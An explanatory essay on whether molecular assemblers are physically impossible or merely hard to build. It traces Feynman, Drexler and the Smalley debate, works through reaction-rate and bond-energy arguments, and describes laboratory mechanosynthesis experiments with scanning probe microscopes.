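# Objections to molecular nanotechnology: which rest on physical law and which on engineering difficulty

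## What is a molecular assembler, and what would it mean to call one impossible?

A molecular assembler is a proposed device that builds structures by positioning reactive molecules so that they bond at chosen sites. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler named it in the 1980s. Chemists already make many kinds of molecules by mixing ingredients and letting heat knock them together. An assembler would instead carry each reactive molecule to its place, much as a factory robot carries a part to a car body. Drexler expects such machines to make far better computers, materials and medical devices than today's, and he has warned about the weapons they could make. Other scientists have replied that the machines cannot work, or that nobody could build them. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, found no scientific consensus on whether such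 manufacturing is feasible even in principle.

Someone who calls a molecular assembler "impossible" may mean that the laws of physics forbid every such machine, that one particular design would fail, or that nobody has the tools to build one yet. These claims need different evidence, and people can easily argue for one but conclude another.

### From Feynman's talk to the nanofactory

Histories of the idea usually start with a talk the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the American Physical Society in Pasadena in December 1959. In *Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Feynman (1959) said that the 24 volumes of the Encyclopaedia Britannica would fit on the head of a pin if they were shrunk 25,000 times, with about 1,000 metal atoms left for each printed dot. He also suggested a way to build small machines. An operator would move levers, and quarter-size mechanical hands would copy the motion to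 build hands a quarter of their own size, which would do the same in turn. Each set would make ten copies, so the hands would multiply as they got smaller. Late in the talk, he asked whether people might one day arrange single atoms as they liked, except in chemically unstable arrangements. He could find nothing in the principles of physics against it, and said people had not done it "because we are too big".

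Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, proposed starting from molecules instead of working down from large mechanical hands, as Feynman had. Living cells already contain molecular parts that hold, pull, turn and cut, and Drexler matched these to workshop equipment. He compared collagen to cables, the rotary motor of a bacterium's tail to motors, and the genetic system to the punched tape that controls a machine tool. Engineers would first learn to design proteins, then make machines out of them, and finally use those machines to build a second generation out of compact, densely bonded solids. These later machines could work without water, at low pressure or at extreme temperatures, and so could use reagents too reactive for a cell.

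An obvious difficulty in 1981 was that nobody could predict how a natural protein folds. Drexler answered that an engineer does not need to, because a designer can choose, from an astronomical number of sequences, the few whose folding is easy to predict. Evolution, by contrast, keeps any protein that folds well enough, whether or not a chemist can understand why.

*Engines of Creation* presented the proposal to general readers in 1986. In the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) describes assemblers as able to bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later survey of the field, reproduces his picture of a single assembler, a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. A tape reader behind the arm triggers its motions and tool changes, and conveyors bring up energy and groups of atoms. Such a machine could also build a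 copy of itself.

Drexler then changed the design in *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book, which replaced sketches with calculations. He used wide safety margins because nobody could test the results. According to GiveWell, the book proposes devices that would position reactive molecules to about 0.1 nanometres, less than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. Each device would perform more than a million building operations a second, and together they would make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). In 2006, Drexler called tiny self-replicating machines "needlessly complex and inefficient" compared with a desktop-scale system.

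That system is the nanofactory, a proposed sealed, fixed factory in which many molecular positioning devices build larger products. It runs on power and simple chemical feedstock, and a data file directs the work. It needs many devices because a kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and one device placing a million atoms a second would take more than a trillion years to build it. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) describes a factory in which machinery joins the output of many small fabricators into larger and larger blocks.

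The definition of an assembler has changed, so an objection to one version may not apply to another. The most ambitious version is a machine that can build anything, which Drexler told GiveWell is not part of his current proposal. Working chemists now use a much more modest definition. *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* describes the assembler as a device that guides reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. The ribosome, the part of a cell that links amino acids into proteins by following instructions in a strand of RNA, already comes close to meeting that definition. Nearly all of the real dispute is about machines between these two extremes, which would build stiff solids quickly and with few errors.

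### Bonds, barriers and mechanosynthesis

In a covalent bond, two atoms share electrons and have less energy together than apart. Separating two singly bonded carbon atoms takes about 3.6 electronvolts (one electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt). That is nearly 140 times kT, the typical energy of thermal motion, which is about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. This is why ordinary warmth does not break a diamond apart.

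Bonds do not simply rearrange themselves whenever a lower-energy arrangement exists. On the way the atoms usually pass through a strained configuration with more energy than either the start or the finish, and the height of that hump is the reaction barrier, E. A standard estimate of how often thermal motion carries a group of atoms over it is

rate ≈ (kT/h) × e^(−E/kT)

where h is Planck's constant and kT/h comes to about 6 × 10¹² per second at room temperature. With a barrier of 0.5 electronvolts the crossing happens some 25,000 times a second. With 1 electronvolt it happens about once in three hours, and with 1.5 about once in 80,000 years. This exponential explains how a metastable structure, one that is not in its lowest-energy state, can still last for ages: diamond at ordinary pressure would have less energy as graphite, and it stays diamond. It also means that anyone who can lower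 the barrier at a single site by a few tenths of an electronvolt can largely decide where a reaction happens.

Mechanosynthesis means making or breaking chosen chemical bonds by mechanically moving the reacting parts together and apart. In the simplest version, an arm holds a tool molecule that carries a reactive group. The arm brings the group to one site on the workpiece, where it bonds. If this new bond is stronger than the group's bond to the tool, the bond to the tool breaks when the arm pulls away, and the group stays on the workpiece. Pressing the parts together can lower the reaction barrier at that site, while all other sites are out of the group's reach.

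Drexler's illustration in *Engines of Creation* is a lumpy molecule with a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface, from which a chemist wants to remove exactly one. Stirring in a reagent seldom achieves this, because small molecules in solution have little to tell one hydrogen from the next. A tool that goes to a position could do it. In a popular account from 1991, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, he compares each tool to a stapler with one staple, and points out that in strong, stable materials two atoms are either bonded or not. A step therefore cannot come out slightly crooked, as a cut in metal can. (It can still put the right group in the wrong place, and that mistake is just as firmly bonded.)

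The arm has to hold its tip still while heat shakes it. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* explains that this requires an extremely stiff arm, and that diamond is the stiffest material available. This is the reason for the interest in making the machine's own parts from diamondoid, a stiff, strongly bonded material with a structure like diamond.

### Three meanings of "impossible"

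A physical limit is an objection that follows from physical law and applies to every possible design. For example, suppose an inventor claims that an engine takes in heat at 600 kelvin, releases waste heat at 300 kelvin, and turns 60% of the intake into work. The second law of thermodynamics caps that share at 1 − 300/600, or half, so the claim is false whatever the engine's design. The cap is zero for a perpetual motion machine that runs on the warmth of the surrounding air, because it has nothing colder to release heat into.

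The verdict on the inventor applies to all designs, including those nobody has thought of yet. A law together with a number establishes it. Inspecting designs one at a time could not, because there would always be another to inspect. A single working engine with 60% efficiency between those two temperatures would refute it.

In a design-specific objection, physics rules out or undermines one design but may leave others open. Feynman discussed one example, the electron microscope. In 1959, electron microscopes could resolve details of about one nanometre, although the wavelength of their electrons was some 200 times smaller. Theorems showed that magnetic or electric lenses with steady, axially symmetrical fields could do no better, so the microscope seemed to have reached its theoretical limit. Feynman replied that "in every theorem there are assumptions" and asked why the field had to be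 symmetrical. In the late 1990s, microscope builders began to fit correctors with deliberately unsymmetrical fields, and resolution soon passed below 0.1 nanometres. The theorems are still true, but people had mistaken a limit on one family of lenses for a limit on all electron microscopes.

Feynman applied the same reasoning to his example of a car one millimetre long. A petrol engine that small loses heat too fast for the fuel to explode, however well it is made, but the car can run on electricity instead.

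A practical obstacle is a lack of tools, knowledge, money, labour or time. Obstacles of this kind kept anyone from putting an object into orbit in 1930. Low orbit takes a speed of about 7.8 kilometres a second. According to the equation Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903, a rocket whose exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres a second must start at least thirteen times heavier than it finishes to reach that speed, before any allowance for air resistance and gravity. That is a severe requirement, but rockets built in stages can meet it. In 1930 the necessary engines, pumps, guidance and funding were all missing, and Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket had climbed only about 12 metres. Sputnik reached orbit in 1957.

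Drexler puts molecular manufacturing in this class. In a 2003 open letter to the chemist Richard Smalley, his best-known critic, he likened theoretical work on it to "pre-Sputnik studies of spaceflight". The comparison fairly describes such studies, but it is weaker as evidence because people remember spaceflight for having succeeded.

### Three tests for an objection

1. Which law does the objection follow from, and what quantity does that law bound? "Atoms are too unruly to handle" supplies neither. An objection from thermal motion can supply both, if its author works out how far heat displaces the tip of an arm of given stiffness and how far off the tip can be before it hits the wrong site. Someone who cannot answer this question has not yet stated a physical limit, though the worry may still be a sound one.

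2. Does anything that exists already break the supposed limit? *Engines of Creation* relies heavily on this test. When Drexler takes up the worries that quantum uncertainty, heat or radiation would make molecular machines unworkable, he points each time to cells, which are full of molecular machines that work.

3. Would unlimited skill and labour remove it? Imagine a designer who makes no mistakes and has as many workers and years as the job takes, but who has to obey the same physics as everybody else. If the obstacle disappears, it was practical. If it remains, the designer can try a different machine, and only an obstacle that survives every change of design is a physical limit.

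A counterexample refutes only the claim it contradicts. The ribosome shows that warm, jostling molecules can build to a programme, but it works in water and makes floppy chains, and Drexler himself notes that no cell makes diamond fibre. The lack of an example in nature shows even less, because evolution finds only what it can reach in small steps. Some people argued that organisms would have evolved advanced molecular machines if such machines were possible and useful. Drexler answered that, by the same reasoning, bone must be a better structural material than graphite composite, and wheel-based technology must be impossible or useless.

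Imagining unlimited skill can also be misleading, because a practical obstacle can still be permanent if removing it costs more than anyone will ever pay.

### What the absence of a law leaves open

The opposite mistake is to conclude from "no law forbids it" that somebody can build it. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer made of brass gears in the 1800s. No law of physics ruled it out, but according to Drexler, endless redesign, inaccurate manufacturing and critics watching the budget kept it from being completed. Even having a working example may not help engineers much. Bacteria have motors, but *Small Machines*, an essay from about 2012, judged such a motor far beyond what engineers could make with the methods of the microchip industry. It also judged that technology of that kind was decades away, at best, from even remotely matching life.

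A route to an assembler is a chain of steps, each of which must be feasible with the tools that the previous steps provided. Drexler's 1981 paper offers such a chain. He argues that a critic who denies the result must hold that protein design will stay infeasible indefinitely, that proteins cannot make up complex machines, or that protein machines cannot build a second generation of machines. He adds that a case for infeasibility would seem to need "some general principle precluding success". That standard is right for a critic who claims a physical limit, but it asks too much of one who only doubts that one of the steps will work, since that critic makes no claim about all possible designs.

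Doubts about the protein design step have not held up well, since by 2006 Drexler could report that designing and making a new protein took weeks. The physicist Richard Jones, whom GiveWell interviewed, doubted the step from soft, wet machines to hard, dry ones, which has no precedent in nature. GiveWell's interviewees generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle, so a person can accept the physics and still doubt the proposed path.

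*Engines of Creation* claims more than this allows. Drexler concludes there that assemblers "definitely are feasible", because existing molecular machines perform the basic functions and parts that perform them can be combined into complex machines. Those premises make a good case for programmable molecular machines of some sort, but not for a diamondoid factory that makes a kilogram of product in three hours, because nothing resembling one exists.

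Drexler also expected the change to spread across the world within ten to fifty years of 1986, and forty of those years have passed. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, a review of what laboratories can make, reports little success so far in producing working machines of the hard kind. Drexler blames the slow progress on a lack of agreement about feasibility and how to proceed, while Jones mainly blames the difficulty of the science. A physical limit or a bad choice of design would also explain why there is still no assembler after forty years.

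## Does chemistry forbid building by positioning molecules?

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules), argued that it does. He told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology. But in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, a 2001 article in Scientific American, he wrote that Drexler's tiny robots would "never" arrive. Two years later, Chemical & Engineering News printed four letters between the two men, with an introduction by Baum (*Nanotechnology*, 2003). Smalley's argument changed during the debate, and the part that holds up best is a remark in his last letter.

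### Fat fingers

Finney (2001), in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, copied the central passages of the article to a mailing list. The first objection runs as follows:

1. Atoms move so as to lower the free energy of their surroundings (roughly, the energy that decides which way a change runs at a given temperature).
2. The electrons that bond one atom to the next respond to the position and identity of every atom nearby.
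3. An arm that inserts an atom must therefore control all the atoms around the site, as well as the new one.
4. This takes a separate manipulator, or "finger", for each atom.
5. The whole region is about a nanometre across, and fingers also consist of atoms, so there is no room for them all.

Smalley put the number of atoms taking part in an ordinary reaction at five to 15.

The argument starts from standard chemistry, and the geometry at the end is also correct. Carbon atoms not bonded to each other stay about 0.34 nanometres apart, so only about nine fingers would fit into a square nanometre even if each were a single atom thick. A finger that thin would also bend like a thread. Drexler agreed in his open letter that "Smalley fingers" are impossible, and said no proposal contains them.

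Drexler and Smalley disagreed about the premise that controlling an atom requires a finger. Drexler's open letter said that assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, not individual atoms. Smalley answered that this would need even more fingers, because each molecule has several atoms to control. Drexler replied that the atoms' bonds to their neighbours already hold them in place. A tool that holds one part of a molecule therefore also controls the rest, and does not need a finger for each atom.

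Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two advocates of assemblers, point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a surface can hold one while a single finger brings the other. This fully answers Smalley only when combined with Drexler's point about bonds, because Smalley was counting atoms and they are counting molecules. As a fallback, they suggest that ordinary chemistry could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk, and positioning devices could then join these larger parts with plenty of room.

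In his last letter, Smalley gave a subtler version of the objection. He wrote that the atoms in a reaction follow a path through a space of many dimensions, and that a robot arm moves along only a few of them. Fifteen atoms, for example, have 45 coordinates, three for each atom. A rigid arm sets at most six numbers, three for the position of what it holds and three for its orientation, so something else must guide the atoms through the remaining dimensions.

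The physicist Richard Jones doubts that anyone will build Drexler's machines, but he rejected Smalley's argument against them in *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, on the blog Soft Machines ("MNT" is molecular nanotechnology). When a chemist heats two ingredients in a flask, no arm guides the atoms, yet the desired product often forms. Jones explains this by picturing energy as height in a landscape. The reactants lie in one deep valley and the product in another, and the lowest route between them crosses a pass. A few side valleys lead to unwanted products. The atoms need no guide because they have almost no chance of wandering up the mountains on either side. If Smalley's reasoning were correct, ordinary chemistry would be impossible too. Fixing one reactant to a surface and holding the other in place should make the reaction easier, because the atoms have fewer ways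 to move.

Jones also cited an experiment in which researchers used a scanning tunnelling microscope to join pieces of two iodobenzene molecules into a biphenyl molecule. He suspected that Smalley's argument would have ruled this out. He cautioned that the team worked at 20 kelvin and had to add and remove electrons with the microscope's tip as well as bring the pieces together.

The fat fingers problem is therefore a real physical limit on Smalley's own design, a machine with a finger for every atom, but not on assemblers in general.

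### Sticky fingers

Smalley's second objection is that the manipulator's atoms will stick to the atom it carries, so it will "often be impossible" to release the atom in the right spot. He then called both problems fundamental and said that nobody could avoid either. That conclusion does not follow from "often", because if release fails with many tools but works with some, a designer can use the ones that work.

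Whether a tool releases the group it carries depends on how strongly the group bonds to the tool and to the workpiece. A graph of the group's energy against its position, with the tool on the left and the workpiece on the right, has a well at each end, and the stronger the bond at that end, the deeper the well. While the tool is far away, a high energy barrier separates the two wells. As the arm brings the tool down, the wells move closer together and the barrier falls until the group can cross. When the arm withdraws, the barrier rises again, with the group most likely in the deeper well.

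Suppose that pulling the group off the tool takes 2.5 electronvolts and pulling it off the workpiece takes 3.6. The group then stays on the workpiece. With the numbers swapped it leaves with the tool, which is the failure Smalley described (and also what a designer wants from a tool that removes atoms). If the group has time to settle before the wall rises, the chance of finding it in the shallower well is about

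e^(−gap/kT)

where the gap is the difference in depth between the wells. A gap of 0.1 electronvolts leaves the group in the wrong place about once in 50 attempts, and a gap of 0.5 less than once in 200 million. The bond to the tool also has to be the weakest link in the whole line from the arm to the workpiece, or something else will tear first.

A tool has to hold its load firmly while carrying it and weakly when releasing it. Some tools could do both by changing how they are bonded to the load. Merkle describes a calculated example in the Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, a defence of Drexler's proposals by the organisation Drexler co-founded. A reactive carbon atom is attached to the tool by a double bond, which consists of a strong sigma bond along the line between the two atoms and a weaker pi bond beside it. The arm lowers the carbon onto a pair of bonded atoms on a diamond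 surface, where it inserts itself with no energy barrier to cross. The arm then turns the tool by 90 degrees, which breaks the pi bond because that bond depends on the two atoms keeping the same alignment. Only the sigma bond still holds the carbon to the tool, and it breaks when the arm pulls away.

This was a quantum-chemical calculation, not an experiment, but experimenters had already shown that a tip can pick up a molecule and release it. *Nanotechnology: radical new science or plus ça change?* (Scott, Jones and Moriarty, 2005) records a 2005 debate in Nottingham at which the engineer David Forrest described work that Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee had published in 1999. At 13 kelvin, Ho and Lee picked up a carbon monoxide molecule from a silver surface by passing a current through an STM tip. They carried it to an iron atom and released it by reversing the current, and the molecule bonded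 to the iron.

This objection also rules out only some designs, those in which the tool still holds its load more tightly than the workpiece does at the moment of release.

### Enzymes and water

In his open letter, Drexler said that assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", need no Smalley fingers. Smalley accepted that a machine with enzymes, which are proteins that speed up particular reactions, could do precise chemistry, and he based a new argument on this. He wrote that controlling a reaction requires a fairly large group of atoms in a complex three-dimensional arrangement, very like an enzyme, to activate one reactant, bring in the other and work on them until they react as desired. But enzymes work only in water, he argued, and nobody can make a crystal of silicon in water, or steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. He concluded that an assembler could make little beyond "the meat and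 bone of biology" unless it used a kind of chemistry that has eluded chemists for centuries.

The argument depends on what "like an enzyme" means. It could mean any tool that surrounds the reactive group with other helpful groups. Drexler accepts the need for such tools and says that groups bound next to the reactive one can reproduce the effects of a solvent or a catalyst. He adds that a positioning device does part of a catalyst's work by keeping the reactants in the best alignment, where their vibrations make them collide more than a trillion times a second. Water matters to the argument only if "like an enzyme" means a folded protein, whose shape depends on its surroundings. Smalley gave no reason why only a folded protein could hold two molecules at the right angle with the right charges beside them.

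The claim about water is also wrong for enzymes. In 1984 Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov reported that a digestive enzyme from pigs works in a liquid that is 99% organic solvent, and that after further drying it still works at 100 °C. According to the Foresight Institute, many enzymes that normally work in water can also work in water-free organic solvents, and a few can act on vapours without any liquid. Klibanov noted that water often causes unwanted side reactions. Drexler said that Smalley's understanding of enzymes was 19 years out of date, in remarks reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly*.

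The Foresight Institute also calls the limits Smalley described "illusory", which is too strong. Living cells make these enzymes and fold them in water before they are dried. The dried proteins usually keep some bound water, and many work far more slowly than they did in water. They also do the same general kind of chemistry as before. The dried pig enzyme exchanges parts between fats and alcohols but cannot make silicon.

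Dry chemistry without enzymes is better evidence against Smalley's conclusion. Drexler points to chemical vapour deposition, in which gases react at a surface to form a solid. Together with reactions in solution, he says, it already yields metals, semiconductors, diamond and carbon nanotubes. The required bonds can therefore form without water. But in vapour deposition the molecules land all over the surface, and nobody chooses the site for each one. Drexler's proposal was new in requiring dry chemistry at chosen sites, and Smalley was entitled to ask how that would work.

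The claim about enzymes and water therefore fails as a physical limit. Smalley also asked where the machine would get its enzymes, how it would notice a damaged one and how it would correct errors. Drexler replied that a nanofactory contains no enzymes or living cells, and that computers would handle control, conveyors would handle transport and spare parts would handle breakdowns. Smalley's questions are about practical obstacles, which remain because someone still has to design and build this equipment.

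### What ribosomes prove

Freitas and Merkle argue that neither finger problem can be fundamental, citing the ribosome, which builds proteins by positioning molecules according to a programme.

The way the ribosome works supports the proponents of building by positioning molecules. A small carrier molecule brings each amino acid. The ribosome accepts the carrier that matches the next piece of the RNA instructions and holds it beside the carrier attached to the growing chain. The chain then moves onto the new amino acid, and its old carrier leaves empty, because the chain's bond to that carrier has more energy than the bond that replaces it. The relative energies of two bonds also determine whether a tool molecule releases its load, and the ribosome makes its transfer without a separate manipulator for each atom.

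So it is possible to build molecules to a programme by positioning their parts. Freitas and Merkle go further, saying that ribosomes appear to contradict the idea that programmed synthesis of diamond is "fundamentally" impossible. But ribosomes contradict only the two reasons Smalley gave for that idea, and there could be others. A ribosome makes one new bond for each link it adds, and the loose chain can fold later. In diamond, each interior carbon atom has four bonds to neighbours that hardly move, so a builder often has to place an atom where it will bond to two or three others.

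At the Nottingham debate, Jones objected to the argument from biology on more general grounds. He agreed that cells prove that sophisticated machines are possible on this scale, but said that these machines are not mechanical in the engineer's sense, even when they look it. Inertia matters in a pump or a gearbox, but it hardly affects a protein in water, whose motion depends mainly on friction and random collisions with the surrounding molecules. Cells make use of these collisions. According to Jones, collisions with water make the molecules in a muscle change shape, and random motion together with sticky surfaces lets complex structures assemble themselves. He put the efficiency of ATP synthase, the rotating enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, at more than 95%.

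A dry machine made of stiff parts would have to work without all of this, so the success of cells is not evidence for or against it. Jones said that he was talking about watery surroundings at about 300 kelvin, and that a machine in a vacuum near absolute zero would face different constraints.

John Storrs Hall, who designs molecular machines on computers, drew the opposite lesson at the same debate. Cats and dogs have no wheels, he said, but bacteria have propellers, and ATP synthase has a shaft that carries torque. Evolution produced such parts only on the smallest scale, so he thinks that physics must favour mechanical engineering there. These parts do resemble engineered ones in form, but a shaft turning in water under constant random collisions provides little evidence about how the dry bearing Hall showed in simulation, which spins about a billion times a second, would behave.

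Forrest described a proposed wheel with pockets around its rim, each shaped to fit one kind of molecule. The pockets pick those molecules out of a liquid on one side, and the wheel passes them to a conveyor on the other. From there on, the machine controls the path and orientation of every molecule. Biology provides a precedent for the selective pockets, which are common in cells, but nothing in a cell resembles the fully controlled interior behind the wheel.

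### How short is the list?

Smalley conceded in his last letter that pushing two molecules together with an arm will produce a reaction, but he wrote that it will usually be the wrong one. Drexler had already suggested addressing this by changing the positions, the reactants or the groups beside them, or by choosing a different product. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that the conditions and products that work reliably could be "anything but a very, very short list".

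Drexler's advice to choose a different product implies that some products can't be built by positioning molecules. The disagreement is therefore about how many can, and neither man estimated the number.

To be on the list, a reaction must be fast enough for Drexler's devices, each of which is meant to perform about a million steps a second. By the standard rate formula, thermal motion carries the reactants over a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts more than 50 million times a second, so the intended reaction would almost certainly happen within a microsecond. With a barrier of 0.5 electronvolts it would take 40 microseconds on average, which is too slow. Every unwanted reaction within reach must have a much higher barrier, about 0.95 electronvolts if it is to happen less than once in a billion steps. The product must also be well below the reactants in energy, or the reaction will run backwards.

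Controlling a tool's position prevents many unwanted reactions, because the tool cannot react with anything it never touches. This is Drexler's main reason for expecting few errors. But unwanted reactions can still happen where the tool meets the surface. The chemical group it carries may bond to the atom next to the intended one, or the surface may rearrange under the tool. Researchers have to check these possibilities for each reaction and each kind of site.

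A short list of reactions can still make a great many products. The ribosome uses a single bond-forming reaction and, in most organisms, 20 kinds of amino acid. That is enough to make 20¹⁰⁰ (about 10¹³⁰) different chains of 100 amino acids, though all of them are proteins. Similarly, a few reactions that remove hydrogen from diamond and add carbon might be enough to make an enormous variety of diamondoid parts, provided they work at edges and corners as well as on flat faces, but they could not make copper wire. So even if Smalley is right that the list is short, that does not rule out a diamondoid nanofactory.

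Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist who won funding to test mechanosynthesis in the laboratory, takes a position close to this. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes him as saying that Smalley "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis" and raised flawed objections to its chemistry. But Moriarty also calls Drexler's choice of material clever, and says he has never understood why people expect the same schemes to work for nearly every other material. One reason he gives, in the comments on another Soft Machines post, *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, is that hydrogen-covered diamond is one of the few surfaces that keep a regular pattern with no unused bonds, so a tool can change it one site at a time. He expects basic problems of surface physics in every proposed system.

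That is a serious difficulty for the assembler in *Engines of Creation*, which was supposed to build almost anything, but it matters less for Drexler's current proposal. In the post itself, Jones writes that *Nanosystems* does not obviously break any physical law, but that many of its vital components are still "black boxes".

Smalley named no law that keeps the list short, so the short list is not a physical limit. It may turn out to be a design-specific objection to positional building in most materials. For diamond it is mainly a practical obstacle, since finding out which reactions work requires calculating and testing them. Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy was not an unspoken admission that the idea could not work, although Smalley ended by treating it as one. But Drexler's side did have very little to show. In 2005 Moriarty pointed out that nobody had yet carried out even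 the most basic step, pulling a hydrogen atom off a diamond surface. Experimenters have since started on the list, most recently with the carbon transfers of 2025 and 2026.

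## What have laboratories built by positioning atoms and molecules?

Experimenters began with atoms that hardly bond to anything. In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM dragged 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface at 4 kelvin to spell out the company's initials. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which holds a sharp metal tip about a nanometre or less above a surface and applies a small voltage. Electrons tunnel across the gap, and the current falls about tenfold for every extra 0.1 nanometres of distance. By raising and lowering the tip to keep the current steady, the instrument traces the heights of single atoms. Moving the tip a little closer can pull an atom along with it. Because xenon is a noble gas, only a weak attraction held the atoms to the nickel, and the letters would not have survived warming to room temperature.

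Researchers next began to make and break covalent bonds, largely by using electrons. In the 1990s they learned to knock single hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface with the current from the tip. Ho and Lee bonded carbon monoxide to iron in 1999, and a year later Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues made the biphenyl molecule that Jones cited against Smalley.

Removing hydrogen has since become a practical way to make electronic devices. A gas such as phosphine reacts with the silicon only where hydrogen is missing, and researchers have used this to build single-atom transistors and quantum logic gates. But the gas molecules still arrive at random angles. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues note in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) that this method can so far place only a few elements with atomic precision, including phosphorus and arsenic.

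Two Japanese-led experiments used mechanical force alone to move strongly bonded atoms to chosen places. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues removed a chosen silicon atom from a surface by pressing on it with the tip of an atomic force microscope, which senses force instead of current. They also put a single atom back into a gap. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues swapped atoms between a tip and a surface of tin and silicon, and wrote the letters "Si" at room temperature. Neither team could choose the arrangement of atoms at the end of the tip.

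### The unknown tip

In mechanosynthesis the end of the tip is one of the reactants, so researchers need to know its structure. Many ways of preparing a tip involve touching it to the surface, which leaves a random cluster of atoms at the end. Researchers can make the end better defined by picking up a known molecule, often carbon monoxide. According to Barrera and colleagues, such tips give better images but have not made covalent reactions reproducible without a voltage.

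Philip Moriarty pressed this point in letters to Chris Phoenix, whose nanofactory design appeared in the first section. Richard Jones introduced the first letter in a December 2004 Soft Machines post, *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, and released the full 56-page correspondence a month later in a second post of the same name.

The letters began with a proposal by Robert Freitas for making a diamond tool. A tool molecule would sit on a surface while diamond grew on it from a gas, forming an upside-down pyramid that a microscope could grip as a handle. Moriarty doubted that diamond would grow in that shape, and Jones thought it probably would not. Phoenix pointed out that Freitas had a second method, lowering a broken tip onto the molecule so that the two bonded. Moriarty replied that Freitas himself had said this method gives an inferior tool, because it does not control the position, angle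 or stiffness of the attached molecule very well.

Moriarty also argued more broadly that surface physics restricts the shape of any tip, whatever technology makes it, because atoms at a surface settle into arrangements that lower their energy. His example was a drawing in *Nanosystems* in which two tools reach the same hydrogen atom from directions at right angles. Even tips with a radius of one nanometre, he wrote, would get in each other's way. Hal Finney answered that the drawing showed a mature technology, and that a critic would have to explain why nobody could ever make a slim enough tool. Moriarty identified a real physical constraint that rules out particular shapes and reactions, but he did not show that every useful shape is unstable.

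As Jones observed in a commentary on Soft Machines, much of the argument turned on how to define mechanosynthesis. Phoenix was willing to count a bare tip as a molecular tool. Moriarty insisted on a reactive molecule that someone had chosen in advance. By his definition the silicon experiment of 2003 did not qualify, and nobody had yet demonstrated even the simplest tool in Drexler's scheme, an ethynyl radical that pulls off a hydrogen atom. (An ethynyl radical is a pair of triple-bonded carbon atoms whose outer member has an unpaired electron, which makes it extremely reactive.)

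Moriarty also worried that the best simulated tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond succeeded only about 20% of the time, which, he wrote, "does not bode well for an experiment". Another concern was that any real sequence of steps would require switching tools and then finding the same atom again. He thought it hopelessly optimistic to expect a basic two-tip system within five years, and he was right.

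The most successful experiments now work in a way that Moriarty described in a side dispute with Drexler. *Nanosystems* sketches a microscope in which a broad bead scans over a flat surface dotted with smaller beads that carry tool molecules. Drexler wrote that the scan would give a low-resolution image of the flat surface. Meaning to correct him, Moriarty objected that the scan would instead produce a separate high-resolution image of the broad bead from each sharp molecule on the surface.

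### A microscope turned upside down

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, did those experiments. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the company grew out of Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017. Its method, inverted-mode STM, puts the sharp, chemically known object on the sample and uses a blunt, flat probe. Barrera and colleagues describe removing a hydrogen atom as follows.

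1. They etch a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall and pass a current through it, which heats it to 1,200 °C for about five minutes. The point melts away into a rounded end with an atomically flat terrace on top, tens of nanometres across. They can clean the same probe this way at least a dozen times. An earlier method, which shaped the probe by pushing it into the sample, took anywhere from a few hours to a month. Finally they coat the terrace with hydrogen, one atom for each silicon atom.

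2. They scatter tool molecules thinly over a second piece of silicon. The body of each molecule is a small cage like a fragment of diamond, with a germanium atom at the top. Three legs bond to the silicon below. The head is a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine, which keeps them from reacting too early.

3. They scan the probe over the sample. Each upright molecule acts as a fixed, sharp tip and produces an image of the terrace above it. A molecule lying on its side gives a faint image or none, so the operator can avoid it. A single molecule can cover a region up to 100 nanometres across.

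4. They raise the voltage to about 4 volts to knock off the iodine. The image changes in height and sharpness at that moment. Ultraviolet light, which chemists know breaks bonds between carbon and iodine, produces the same change.

5. They line the exposed carbon up with one hydrogen atom and set the voltage to zero. The probe and molecule then move 0.2 nanometres closer together and back again, and the team takes another image. If nothing has happened, they repeat the approach 0.05 nanometres deeper.

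6. Once the image shows a change, they move the probe over a fresh molecule and photograph the same spot. A bright mark appears where the hydrogen used to be.

The last step deals with Moriarty's worry about changing tools. The workpiece is on the probe and many tools lie beneath it, so an operator changes tools by moving the probe sideways. Each new tool also provides an image of the worksite before the tool reacts.

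Heat contributes almost nothing to the reaction, because the experiments run at 4.4 kelvin. At that temperature, a barrier of only 0.02 electronvolts would delay a reaction for nearly 30,000 years, by the rate formula in the first section. Bringing the two sides together therefore has to remove the barrier. Barrera and colleagues calculated that the barrier is about 1.2 electronvolts when the two sides are 0.1 nanometres too far apart, and zero once they have closed that distance. Hydrogen is light enough to tunnel through a thin barrier, so it probably crosses slightly earlier. The hydrogen then stays with the carbon when the probe withdraws, because its energy is about 2 electronvolts lower there. Merkle and others had described this mechanism on paper.

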